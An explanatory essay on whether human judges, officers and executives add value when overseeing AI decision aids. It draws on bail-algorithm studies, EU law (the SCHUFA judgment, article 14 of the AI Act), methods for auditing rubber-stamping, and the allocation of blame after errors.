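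With the full method, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent of all the judges did no better than chance. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, without any increase in releases. That amounts to roughly 750 more people who missed court or were arrested over the whole period.

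The study's figures imply that roughly 70 percent of the high-risk defendants whom judges released against advice stayed out of trouble. By the override rule from the 1,000 cases, most of those releases were right if both errors are equally bad. The algorithm's advice to jail such people makes sense only if a missed hearing or new arrest is at least twice as bad as jailing someone needlessly, which is a value judgment, not a prediction. Still, the judges could have done better by releasing just as many people but choosing safer ones.

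The better judges seemed to gain from information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, and they were more likely to have worked in law enforcement. Their release rate fell by up to about 12 percentage points after they heard an unrelated case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, according to a graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study.

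With about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to tell reliably which judges were good, so the court could not simply let the best 10 percent override the score and require the rest to follow it. The judges also had little chance to learn from the defendant, because they usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. The study is strong evidence against having a judge second-guess a score using the same paperwork, but weaker evidence about judges who listen to the defendant before deciding.

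### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history, in a randomly chosen half of 1,891 first arrest cases. The judges then either required cash bail or released the defendant on a signature, without a deposit.

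Randomisation solves part of the missing-outcome problem. Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants without seeing the score, and 560 of those released behave well. In another 1,000 cases, judges see the score and also release 700, of whom 580 behave well. Nobody knows how many defendants in either group would have behaved well if released, but the cases were assigned at random, so the number should be about the same in both. The judges who saw the score must therefore have imposed bail needlessly on about 20 fewer people.

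In the real trial, judges agreed with the score in about 75 percent of cases when they saw it and about 70 percent when they didn't, but seeing it made no significant difference to their error rate.

The trial had no cases decided by the score alone. When following the score would have meant release but the judge imposed bail, the researchers could not observe what the defendant would have done if released without bail, so they calculated a range for the score's errors. Even so, relying on the score alone would clearly have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judges imposed. So would relying on Llama 3, an open-source language model, given the same facts about each defendant.

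They also calculated how the comparison depends on how bad each of the two errors is considered to be. For missed hearings, the judges did better than the score if needless cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then failed to appear. For new violent crimes, they did better if needless bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as the crime. Below these thresholds, the data did not show which did better, and the score did not come out ahead at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

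Wisconsin's judges therefore look better than those in the mid-Atlantic city, but the two studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested how well the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. The Wisconsin study tested the recommendations as the court received them, including the threshold for bail. The score recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while the judges imposed it in about 25 percent. A score that ranks people well will still produce needless bail if its designers set the threshold too low. A court should check whether a different threshold would remove its judges' advantage before concluding that they are better than the software.

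The Wisconsin results are also provisional. They cover about 40 percent of the cases in the trial, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method. Llama 3 is an old model by 2026 standards, and nobody had trained it on local outcomes.

### What advice does to the judge

In *Man and Machine*, a review of the research on risk assessment, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A more accurate model will not help much if judges mostly ignore its advice.

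Recommendations can still matter in close cases. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright thinks the recommendation may change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, if a judge releases a man on the algorithm's advice and he commits a crime, the judge can point to the advice.

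Fear of blame may change how judges use advice without much improving their decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon went back to normal. Misconduct hardly changed, so the extra jailing brought almost no gain in safety. This weakens the argument that judges should stay human because the public can punish them. Elections are a crude form of accountability, though, and review by an appeal court that reads the judges' reasons might improve decisions more.

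An override can also undo a fair recommendation. In *It's only fair when I think it's fair* (Zipperling, Deck and colleagues, 2025), participants assessed loan applicants or predicted reoffending with AI advice. They overrode the AI more often when its treatment of men and women differed from their own. A biased person could therefore turn recommendations that treated the sexes equally into biased decisions.

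### Results beyond the courtroom

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, where *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination did better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

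That pattern fits the override arithmetic. A person who is better than the AI can usually tell which advice to reject, while someone worse than the AI will often reject good advice. This is a reason to doubt that human control becomes safer as AI improves, because the human is most likely to do harm when the AI is better.

Most of those experiments used older, non-generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI using 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. The results were similar. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). Combinations did better when the person and the AI divided the work, but these comparisons were exploratory and do not prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

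There are several reasons not to apply the −0.35 directly to a court or a boardroom:

- It comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. Leaving out the outliers reduces it to −0.20.
- Results varied enormously between experiments, which measured everything from speed to creative quality.
- Researchers identified the better performer after seeing the scores. Picking the higher of two noisy scores sets a slightly unfair standard for the combination.
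- AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work.
- The analysis includes only peer-reviewed studies, so many of the models are probably older than those in use in late 2026.

Adding a person to a good AI does not necessarily make it more accurate. An institution that assumes it does should test both its own staff working with the AI and the AI alone.

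### Identifying aircraft with a machine's help

Military crews can err by trusting a machine too much or too little. In 2003, a Patriot missile system's mistakes in identifying aircraft contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The crews' habit of leaving the system on automatic settings, an example of automation bias, made things worse. The crew of the American warship *Vincennes* made the opposite error, which Heller warned about, when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) recounts that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

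To find out who relies on AI too much or too little, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task with help from a human or an AI. As they expected, reliance on the AI depended on how much people knew about AI. People with the least experience were slightly too reluctant to use its advice, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short training course could therefore make officers worse at using AI advice if it gave them confidence without teaching them how the system fails.

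The 2026 study gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 similar members of the public. Participants identified an aircraft, received advice, and could then change their answer. The cadets were better at judging when to rely on the algorithm. Their training may be the reason, but the experiment can't prove this because people who choose a military career may differ in other ways. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and a 12-minute survey doesn't reproduce the conditions of a missile attack.

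Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has seen 500 correct identifications has little reason to study the next one closely. As AI improves, useful overrides therefore become harder to find, and people become less likely to look for them.

### What the averages leave out

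Accuracy has a clear meaning in bail cases only because the law gives the judge a narrow aim. Angelova and colleagues point out that in sentencing, a judge may pursue several aims at once, while an algorithm often predicts only one of them. A sentence can be just even if it doesn't prevent a new crime. Posner and Saran avoided this problem in their tests by asking which law applied, but lawyers disagree about the right answer in many rulings. Even in bail cases, researchers usually count arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol.

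Accuracy is harder to measure for executives and commanders. A board that closes a plant never learns what would have happened if the plant had stayed open, and there aren't thousands of similar plants to compare. A commander may never learn whether a man he decided not to attack was a fighter. Researchers could compare officers and AI on old cases whose facts investigators later established, but those would be the cases whose facts were easier to establish. In these jobs, a claim that the AI is more or less accurate than the person usually applies to one measurable part of the work.

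Rare disasters are also missing from most of the data. If an AI makes a catastrophic mistake once in 10,000 cases, there is about an 83 percent chance that it won't occur in a trial the size of the Wisconsin one. Yet whether the human is worth keeping could depend on that mistake. In the worked example, the judge who overrode badly added 60 errors per 1,000 cases, or 600 per 10,000. If she also prevented one disaster as bad as 1,000 ordinary errors in those 10,000 cases, she would prevent more harm than she caused. This is the best statistical argument for keeping someone like Petrov, but it depends on the human noticing the disaster coming after thousands of correct recommendations. It also leaves out disasters that people cause, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did.

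An average error rate can also hide the risk that every copy of an AI makes the same mistake. Suppose 100 courts must decide how to treat defendants with no fixed address. Each court's human judge has a 10 percent chance of adopting a mistaken approach, independently of the others. A single model serving all the courts has a 6 percent chance of adopting one. On average, 10 courts will be wrong with human judges and 6 with the model. But the model has a 6 percent chance of being wrong in all 100 courts, whereas more than 20 of the human judges will almost never be wrong at once.

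The model is still better if total harm is proportional to the number of courts that are wrong, but it may not be if harm grows faster than that. For example, if harm rises with the square of the number of wrong courts, the average harm is 109 units with human judges and 600 with the model. Harm from wrongful refusals of bail might grow a little like this once the jails are full and every case slows down. The danger is clearer in war, because an enemy who discovers one thing that a weapon fails to recognise can exploit it against every copy.

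Human judges are not fully independent of one another, since they attend the same law schools and read the same news. Their errors become more alike if they all receive the same AI advice and nearly always follow it, so having a judge oversee each copy of the AI helps only if she uses information of her own. Buying models from several companies may not solve the problem, because models from different families may still make similar errors, as Vaccaro and colleagues warn about the AI agents in their study.

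Armies may be losing some of their protection against shared errors as they cut staff. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using the Maven Smart System, an AI targeting tool, needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 support staff during the Iraq war. Many of the 2,000 probably did routine work, but 20 people have fewer chances to notice that the system is making the same mistake everywhere.

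## Arranging the role so that the human really decides

Military officers, judges and executives can catch an AI system's repeated mistake only if they are in a position to reject what it proposes. Legal authority alone isn't enough, because someone can hold it and still approve everything.

### What real authority requires

An office-holder needs the power to reject the AI's advice, protection from punishment for doing so, the time and competence to assess the advice, and information that does not all come from the AI.

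The person deciding usually has the formal power to refuse the AI's advice, but is less likely to use it when refusing takes more work than agreeing. Suppose a court's software lets a judge accept a bail recommendation with one click but requires a written explanation and a supervisor's code if she rejects it. By the thirtieth case of the day, she will probably reject fewer recommendations. The Decision Lab's *Aligning AI Deployment With Human Accountability*, a consultancy's guide for organisations, suggests asking for a brief justification whether a person accepts the advice or overrides it. This makes the effort more equal but slows down every case.

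Austria's public employment service introduced an algorithm that grouped jobseekers by their predicted chances of finding work and marked people down for being women, being older or having health problems. The service described the tool as a second opinion. According to The Decision Lab, regulators pointed out that caseworkers had heavy caseloads and very little time for each person, so nobody could assume that they reviewed its results meaningfully. Courts could easily repeat this mistake if drafting software halved the time a judge needed for each case and the court then doubled her caseload, leaving her no extra time to check the drafts.

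Evidence can look independent of an AI's output when it isn't. Police in Michigan investigating a robbery ran a facial recognition search that wrongly matched Robert Williams. Detroit detectives put his photo in a line-up, a witness picked him out, and an officer obtained a warrant for his arrest. The witness seemed to confirm the match, but she saw his photo only because of it. A judge who wants a real check on an AI's recommendation has to ask where the other evidence came from.

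Decision-makers can be experts in their field without knowing how the AI that advises them goes wrong. In a 2023 experiment cited by The Decision Lab, doctors diagnosed patients more accurately with ordinary AI predictions, but their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when the predictions were systematically biased. Explanations of the AI's predictions did not remove the effect.

A lack of protection from punishment is the hardest failure to notice. A commander who cancels a recommended strike may have to explain why a fighter escaped, while one who approves it along with everyone else rarely has to explain anything. Elected judges face a similar pressure, which may be why they more often followed advice to jail defendants just before an election. Superiors can reduce this pressure by reviewing a random sample of approvals as closely as they review overrides.

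### Five ways to combine a person and an AI

**Deciding before seeing the advice.** The judge records a provisional decision and her main reasons, then sees the AI's recommendation and may change her mind. This gives her her own view to compare with the advice, and the record shows how often the advice changed the outcome. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing because they make people think before they can rely on the AI. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) reports that experiments have found cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance on average, but mostly among people who enjoy hard thinking. Participants also tended to think a problem through when they felt able to solve it themselves and to rely on the AI when they did not, which is when its errors are hardest for them to notice.

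The main drawback of having a judge enter her own answer before she sees the AI's recommendation is the time it takes, since she does the whole job without help. She may also cling to her first answer and reject good advice, or enter a careless guess just to see the recommendation. The arrangement suits sentencing, contested bail hearings, a board's decision to close a plant, and strikes that a commander plans days ahead, but it is too slow for defending a ship under missile attack.

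Showing people the AI's advice before they form their own view is the fastest arrangement and the easiest to buy, because most software already works this way. A summary that points a judge to the three relevant pages in a file of 200 can improve her decision. But seeing the advice first also makes its errors more persuasive. The Decision Lab describes a study in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in simulated cases. When the prescribing system gave wrong guidance, they made 56.9 percent more errors of the kind where someone follows bad advice than when they had no guidance.

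An executive setting prices or ordering stock can reasonably see the AI's advice before forming a view, because the company can soon reverse a mistake. A court could do the same for scheduling or checking citations. Seeing the advice first is a poor arrangement when a judge is deciding whether someone goes to jail. The exception is when the AI is so much better than the judge that the court would rather she followed it, but then it is odd to say that she is the one deciding.

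**Two independent AI advisers.** If two systems advise on the same case, the office-holder can spend her time on the cases where they disagree. Suppose each is wrong in 60 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in about 113 cases and both be wrong in about 4, so a judge who studied the 113 carefully and approved the rest would miss very few errors. But if half of each system's errors are shared, they will disagree in 60 cases and both be wrong in 30. Those 30 errors will look safer than they would with one adviser, because both systems gave the same answer.

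The benefit therefore depends on how different the systems are. Two models that both receive the clerk's false record of a missed hearing will probably make the same mistake. Buying a second model is cheap for a board that makes a few large decisions a year, so this arrangement suits executives. It also suits commanders if the two systems use different sensors. Courts already have a version of it, since each side's lawyer advises the judge and has a strong reason to challenge the other's advice.

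The EU AI Act applies a similar idea to people. With some exceptions, it forbids acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition in a crowd, unless at least two competent people have verified the match separately, so countersigning the first person's check would not be enough.

When the human has only a veto, the AI acts unless a person stops it. This is sometimes the only arrangement fast enough for missile defence, and it can suit a company whose software changes thousands of prices a day. Its weakness is that doing nothing counts as approval. If the supervisor is distracted or has 400 decisions on her screen, the AI decides, even though the log lists a human as in charge.

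Giving judges only a veto over the AI's decisions is not enough, because a defendant could go to jail without any person having decided to put him there. A legislature could avoid this by letting the AI order release for minor charges, subject to a judge's veto, while letting only a judge order jail. The public would bear any harm from the AI's wrongful releases, but no one would be jailed because a judge failed to review the AI's decision. An army could similarly require a commander's approval to start an attack and let any officer in the chain of command cancel it.

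**The AI decides, and a human hears any appeal.** People then spend time only on disputed decisions. An appeal also brings in information the AI may have lacked, because the person who lost explains what went wrong. This arrangement suits small civil claims, parking fines and customers' complaints to companies. It does not work for military decisions to attack, because people killed in the attack cannot appeal.

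Some people with good cases will not appeal, though, and nobody appeals against a mistake in their own favour. The court could partly correct for this by having a judge decide a random 2 percent of the unappealed cases again. The judge should decide both these cases and ordinary appeals before seeing the AI's answer. Otherwise she would be seeing the advice before forming her own view, and that advice would already be in force.

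### When a score counts as the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a form of the defence that a company's software only advises and a person always decides. SCHUFA is a German agency that gives lenders and other companies a score for how likely a consumer is to pay. A company refused a woman known as OQ a loan after it received negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the decisions.

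The case turned on article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that meets three conditions:

1. There is a "decision", which the Court read broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. It is based solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scores were.
3. It has legal effects on the person or affects her in a similarly significant way.

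The third condition was met because lenders drew "strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The CJEU therefore held that the score itself was the decision, although a bank made the final choice. It reasoned that the opposite ruling would leave a gap in legal protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it would not count as the decision-maker, and the bank could not explain it without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it.

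Article 22 works as a ban that applies even if the person affected doesn't invoke it. A decision that falls under it is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the safeguards must include a right to human intervention and to contest the decision.

This test is better than asking whether a person signed, because it depends on what happens after the score arrives. It would also catch some arrangements that a ban on deciding "solely" by AI, like the one in India's draft court rules, might miss. If an employer uses software to rank 500 applicants and interviews only the top ten, it has rejected 490 people without anyone reading their files.

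But the Court gave no figure for how strongly others must draw on a score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. A lender that could show it often approves people with poor scores might get a different result. A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous, since people will nearly always follow a score that is nearly always right. The test could also tempt a bank to have its staff reject a few arbitrary recommendations each month so that its lawyers can cite the overrides.

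The GDPR does not govern criminal trials or military targeting. But a separate 2016 EU directive contains a similar ban on automated decisions in criminal justice, so a defendant's lawyer could argue that the Court's reasoning should also apply to a risk score.

### Article 14 and its new dates

The SCHUFA judgment concerns how much influence a score had, while article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns the people who oversee an AI system. The provider of a high-risk system must build and supply it so that those people can understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. According to the European Commission's page *Article 14*, they must also be able to keep the danger of over-reliance in mind, since people may accept what a system produces without thinking. Article 26 requires whoever uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary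 competence, training, authority and support.

Together these articles cover competence and the power to refuse quite well. They are weaker on time, which they cover only if a regulator counts a reasonable caseload as "support", and they do not mention punishment for overriding the AI. The wording about over-reliance is weaker still, because a judge may know that people trust machines too much and go on doing it herself.

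Regulators will also find compliance hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily handle a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can confirm that a screen has an override button, but whether anyone will press it at the right moment depends on the people and the workplace as well as the product.

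Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include helping judges apply the law and many decisions about hiring and dismissing workers, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

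A system already in use on the relevant date must comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A court that buys a drafting tool in 2027 and does not change its design significantly could therefore use it for about three years before article 14 applies. A private employer in the same position might never have to comply. The Act excludes military systems, and software that advises a board on strategy is not on the high-risk list.

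### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, thinks such rules rest on a mistake. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021; final version 2022) surveys 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight. Many of them call for "meaningful" oversight by people who can override the algorithm, understand it and avoid relying on it too heavily.

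Green argues that the evidence shows people cannot reliably judge an algorithm's advice. They follow bad advice and reject good advice, and explanations often don't help them tell the difference. Reviewing a decision after the algorithm has made it is no better, because the reviewer starts from the algorithm's answer. He later told the *Financial Times* that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review, as quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

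He also argues that when lawmakers rely on oversight that does not work, the presence of a person makes it acceptable to use an algorithm that nobody would let decide alone. In *Loomis*, for example, the Wisconsin court allowed a secret and locally untested score on the understanding that judges would treat it with caution. If the algorithm then does harm, the vendor and the agency can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. On this view, a legislature can produce human-washing by passing a well-meant law, even if no official is dishonest. The surveys suggest that the public cannot detect human-washing.

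Green would move the burden from the individual to the institution. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only if the justification was approved.

Green's claim about human ability is somewhat too strong if it means that oversight never works. The Wisconsin judges imposed less needless cash bail than following the score would have produced, and 10 percent of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city beat the algorithm. Green concedes that some improvement is possible, and the experiments on cognitive forcing support this. So does research cited by The Decision Lab, in which people who were shown rare failures of an automated system during training checked it more carefully, though they still relied on it too much.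 Green can still make the narrower claim that no legislature should assume oversight works until someone has tested it, and most of the rules he surveyed fail that standard.

A defender of human judges can also reply that catching errors is only part of the job. A judge hears the defendant, gives reasons and answers to an appeal court, and she may do these things well even if she rarely spots a faulty score. This argument holds only for a judge who listens and thinks, because one who just signs an AI's draft is not giving her own reasons.

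Institutional oversight has its own problems, since the officials who examine a vendor's evidence can be as credulous as a judge looking at a score, and few members of the public will read a validation study. But these officials have several months to examine one system, while a bail judge reviews 40 files in a day. They can also demand an experiment, which no judge can run from the bench. A court could use both kinds of oversight and refuse to rely on its judges' review until a test had shown which errors that review catches.

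### How to detect rubber-stamping

An auditor who suspects that an office-holder is rubber-stamping has four main signals. Each of them can also have an innocent explanation.

| Signal | What should raise suspicion | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Almost no overrides, although tests show that the AI is wrong in 6 percent of cases | The AI makes fewer errors in the cases this judge hears |
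| Time per case | The same few minutes for a file of 5 pages and one of 200 | She read the file before opening the recommendation |
| Written reasons | They repeat the AI's draft and mention no fact missing from it | The draft was complete and correct |
| Planted errors | She approves most of the wrong recommendations in simulated files | The errors were too subtle for anyone to catch |

Override rates are the easiest measure to collect, but they are also the easiest to misread. If a judge has followed all of 500 recommendations from a system that errs 6 percent of the time, she has probably accepted about 30 errors. But a high override rate doesn't show good judgment, as the overrides in the mid-Atlantic city showed. The best comparison is between judges who receive cases at random. If one of them never overrides the system and her colleagues do so in one case out of ten, the auditor should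 look at her files first.

The time log and the written reasons are easy to fake. A judge can leave a file open while she has lunch, and a language model can rephrase its own draft in her style within seconds. An auditor could get evidence that is harder to fake by picking a recent case and asking her, without letting her consult the file, what she thought was the strongest argument against her ruling.

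The auditor also has to know which AI the judge used. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people involved with AI in British public services. Some reported that council staff secretly put sensitive case notes into tools like ChatGPT. One said the council's traffic to ChatGPT showed more than a thousand users a month. If judges do the same, the official system's log could make it look as though a judge worked carefully and independently on a ruling that a different model wrote.

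Planting errors in the AI's advice gives the most direct evidence of whether the human is really checking it. Airports already use this method, inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage to see whether screeners notice. A court should plant errors only in simulated case files, because an error that a judge missed in a real case could put someone in jail.

Suppose a court gives its judges simulated bail files that contain 40 wrong recommendations, and the judges catch 6, or 15 percent. Because there are so few planted errors, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 7 to 29 percent. Even at the top of that range, the judges would miss about seven errors in ten, so the court can no longer tell the public that they catch most mistakes of this kind.

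The result does not prove that the judges were careless, because the files may have been hard. To find out, the court should give the same 40 files to similar judges without a recommendation. If they decide 34 correctly, the advice misled the first group. If they decide only 8 correctly, the problem is the judges' knowledge or the files.

It also does not prove that the judges' review is worthless. If the real system makes 60 errors in 1,000 cases and the judges catch 15 percent of them, they correct 9 errors. If all errors count equally, the review does more good than harm as long as the judges wrongly reject fewer than 9 of the 940 correct recommendations, which is less than 1 percent. The test must therefore also include many correct recommendations. Even if the judges wrongly rejected none of them, the court would need about 300 to be reasonably sure that their true rate of wrongful rejection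 was below 1 percent.

The proportion of errors among the files also affects how carefully judges check. At a real error rate of 6 percent, 40 errors belong among about 670 files. If a court puts them among 100 to save money, the judges will soon notice that the system is often wrong and start checking harder than they would at work. Their real catch rate could then be lower than 15 percent. The interval is also too narrow if a few judges handled most of the files, since one inattentive judge could account for many of the misses.

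After a bad result, the most useful step is to change the arrangement and test again. The court might have judges decide before they see the AI's advice, then repeat the exercise with new files. It would need about 50 planted errors under each arrangement to reliably detect a rise from 15 to 40 percent in the share that judges catch.

Someone other than the vendor and the officials who bought the system should run these tests. The results should go first to the judges, and the public should see them only as totals. If a chief judge used individual override rates to decide promotions, judges would have one more reason to accept the AI's advice, or a reason to reject it at random.

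### Keeping the skill to disagree

A judge who now catches 15 percent of errors may catch fewer in ten years if she spends those years approving drafts. She learned to spot a weak argument by writing hundreds of judgments herself, and her successors may never do so. Judges would then supervise the same AI less capably, even though no one had changed the rules.

The clearest measurement of such a loss comes from medicine. In 2025 *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in about 28 percent of patients before its introduction and about 22 percent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop. The result is still worrying because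 the doctors were experienced and the change took only months.

Evidence about legal, business and military decisions is much thinner. De Jong notes that most experiments on AI advice last a single session, so they cannot show whether a skill survives years of use. He cites longer-term research on chess players, some of whom improved with AI feedback while others stagnated, depending on how they chose to use it. He also cites a 2026 study in which people did better on a task with a language model but became overconfident about how well they had done. A judge with the same overconfidence would not notice that she was losing the ability to work alone.

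Prompts that make people think may also lose their effect. De Jong warns that users may learn to answer a familiar prompt without thinking, as they learn to dismiss warning messages. He adds that someone who reflects only when software prompts her may never form the habit of doing so on her own.

New judges need different treatment from experienced ones. Deciding without AI advice gives novices practice in reasoning, but it may be tedious for experts who can already assess that advice. A court could have new judges decide their first few hundred cases without AI, then show them its advice only after they have made their own decision. Their training should include real cases in which the system failed, such as one where a false record raised a score.

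Experienced judges need practice too. If a judge hears 600 bail cases a year and a random tenth of them come without a recommendation, she decides 60 unaided. The court can also use those cases to measure how well its judges do alone, which it needs to know to interpret every other test. Some defendants would go without advice that might have helped them, but the court could reduce this risk by running the AI after the judge has decided and having a second judge review any serious disagreement before the order takes effect.

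The law is moving away from demanding such training. Until July 2026, the EU AI Act required organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. The European Union relaxed this because it burdened smaller firms, and organisations must now take measures to support that understanding. Meanwhile, Lyu and colleagues list insufficiently prepared staff among the five main problems their interviewees described in local government.

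Armies are probably best placed to preserve human decision-making skill, because they already train for equipment that breaks. In an exercise, they can jam the targeting system, or feed it false data without telling the officers, and count how many notice. Companies have no similar tradition. Chief executives have usually learned by running a shop, a factory or a division, and AI managers would take those jobs first. A board that wants human candidates in 15 years may have to keep people in charge of some divisions even where an AI would earn more. Shareholders who plan to sell next year have little reason to pay for that.

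## Assigning blame and liability after a wrong decision

Even a court that trains and tests its judges will sometimes jail the wrong person on an AI's advice. The judge who signed the order is the easiest person to blame, but she may not be the one who could have prevented the mistake. How an institution assigns blame also affects how its office-holders respond to advice in the future.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

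*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology's reputation. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot shut off, leaving the pilots to fly without the protections that normally prevent a stall. One of them pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. The nose rose so steeply that the computer treated its reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again.

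American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion and said less about the tubes, which Airbus already knew could ice up and had begun to replace on other planes. Regulators also counted an autopilot as working if it gave the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover went wrong, only the pilot could officially have failed. A court creates the same problem if it certifies a bail score because judges can override it, since every error the score makes then counts as a judge's failure to override.

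Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall, so they bear some of the blame. Someone in a moral crumple zone may have made a real mistake but still takes more of the blame than their share of the control justifies.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. The patients' pain was the technicians' only sign that anything was wrong, and the public heard of the accidents only after months of inquiries. Elish expects operators to become crumple zones soon after a highly publicised accident, especially where they could see trouble but lacked the information or authority to deal with it.

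A bail judge fits this description if she has 40 files to get through, cannot see what went into the score and did not choose the threshold. If she follows the score and releases a man who kills someone that week, newspapers will name her and not the vendor. She does not fit it if she can see the inputs and has time to read them.

Chief executives are rarely in the crumple zone, where people are blamed for failures they had little control over, because they choose the system, the staff and the deadlines. When a company's AI fails, the person in that position is more likely to be a branch manager or an analyst. In an army, a clear example is the officer who approves targets at three a minute, but not the general who set that pace and the limit on casualties.

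### Who people blame when an AI advises

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, ran two online experiments on bail decisions, each with about 200 Americans. Every participant read eight short reports about real defendants from Broward County, Florida. The researchers had converted the defendants' COMPAS scores into advice to grant or deny bail. In the first experiment, either an AI or another human judge advised a judge early in her career. In the second, either an AI or a human judge made the decision. Participants then rated their agreement with statements about the adviser or decision-maker, such as that it deserved blame or should compensate those it had harmed.

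In both experiments, participants blamed the AI and the human about equally, and were about equally willing to say that each had caused the outcome and should be liable for it. They saw the human as having more authority, more of the necessary skill and more of a duty to protect people. For both humans and AI, they agreed most strongly that whoever gave the advice or made the decision should justify it.

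This suggests that people will direct some blame at a machine that cannot suffer from it, as one would expect from Danaher's retribution gap. But blame and liability received the lowest ratings of all, so the human and the AI may look equal partly because participants blamed neither very much. Participants in the first experiment also rated only the adviser and not the judge, who followed the advice every time. The results therefore cannot show how much blame she would have kept or what would have happened if she had rejected the advice.

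Experiments about doctors do test how people judge someone who rejects AI advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. In the story, an AI recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 mg or an unusual 4,500 mg. Her doctor gives either the recommended dose or the other one. The treatment harms her in every version, so the doctor has either followed bad advice or rejected good advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same choice.

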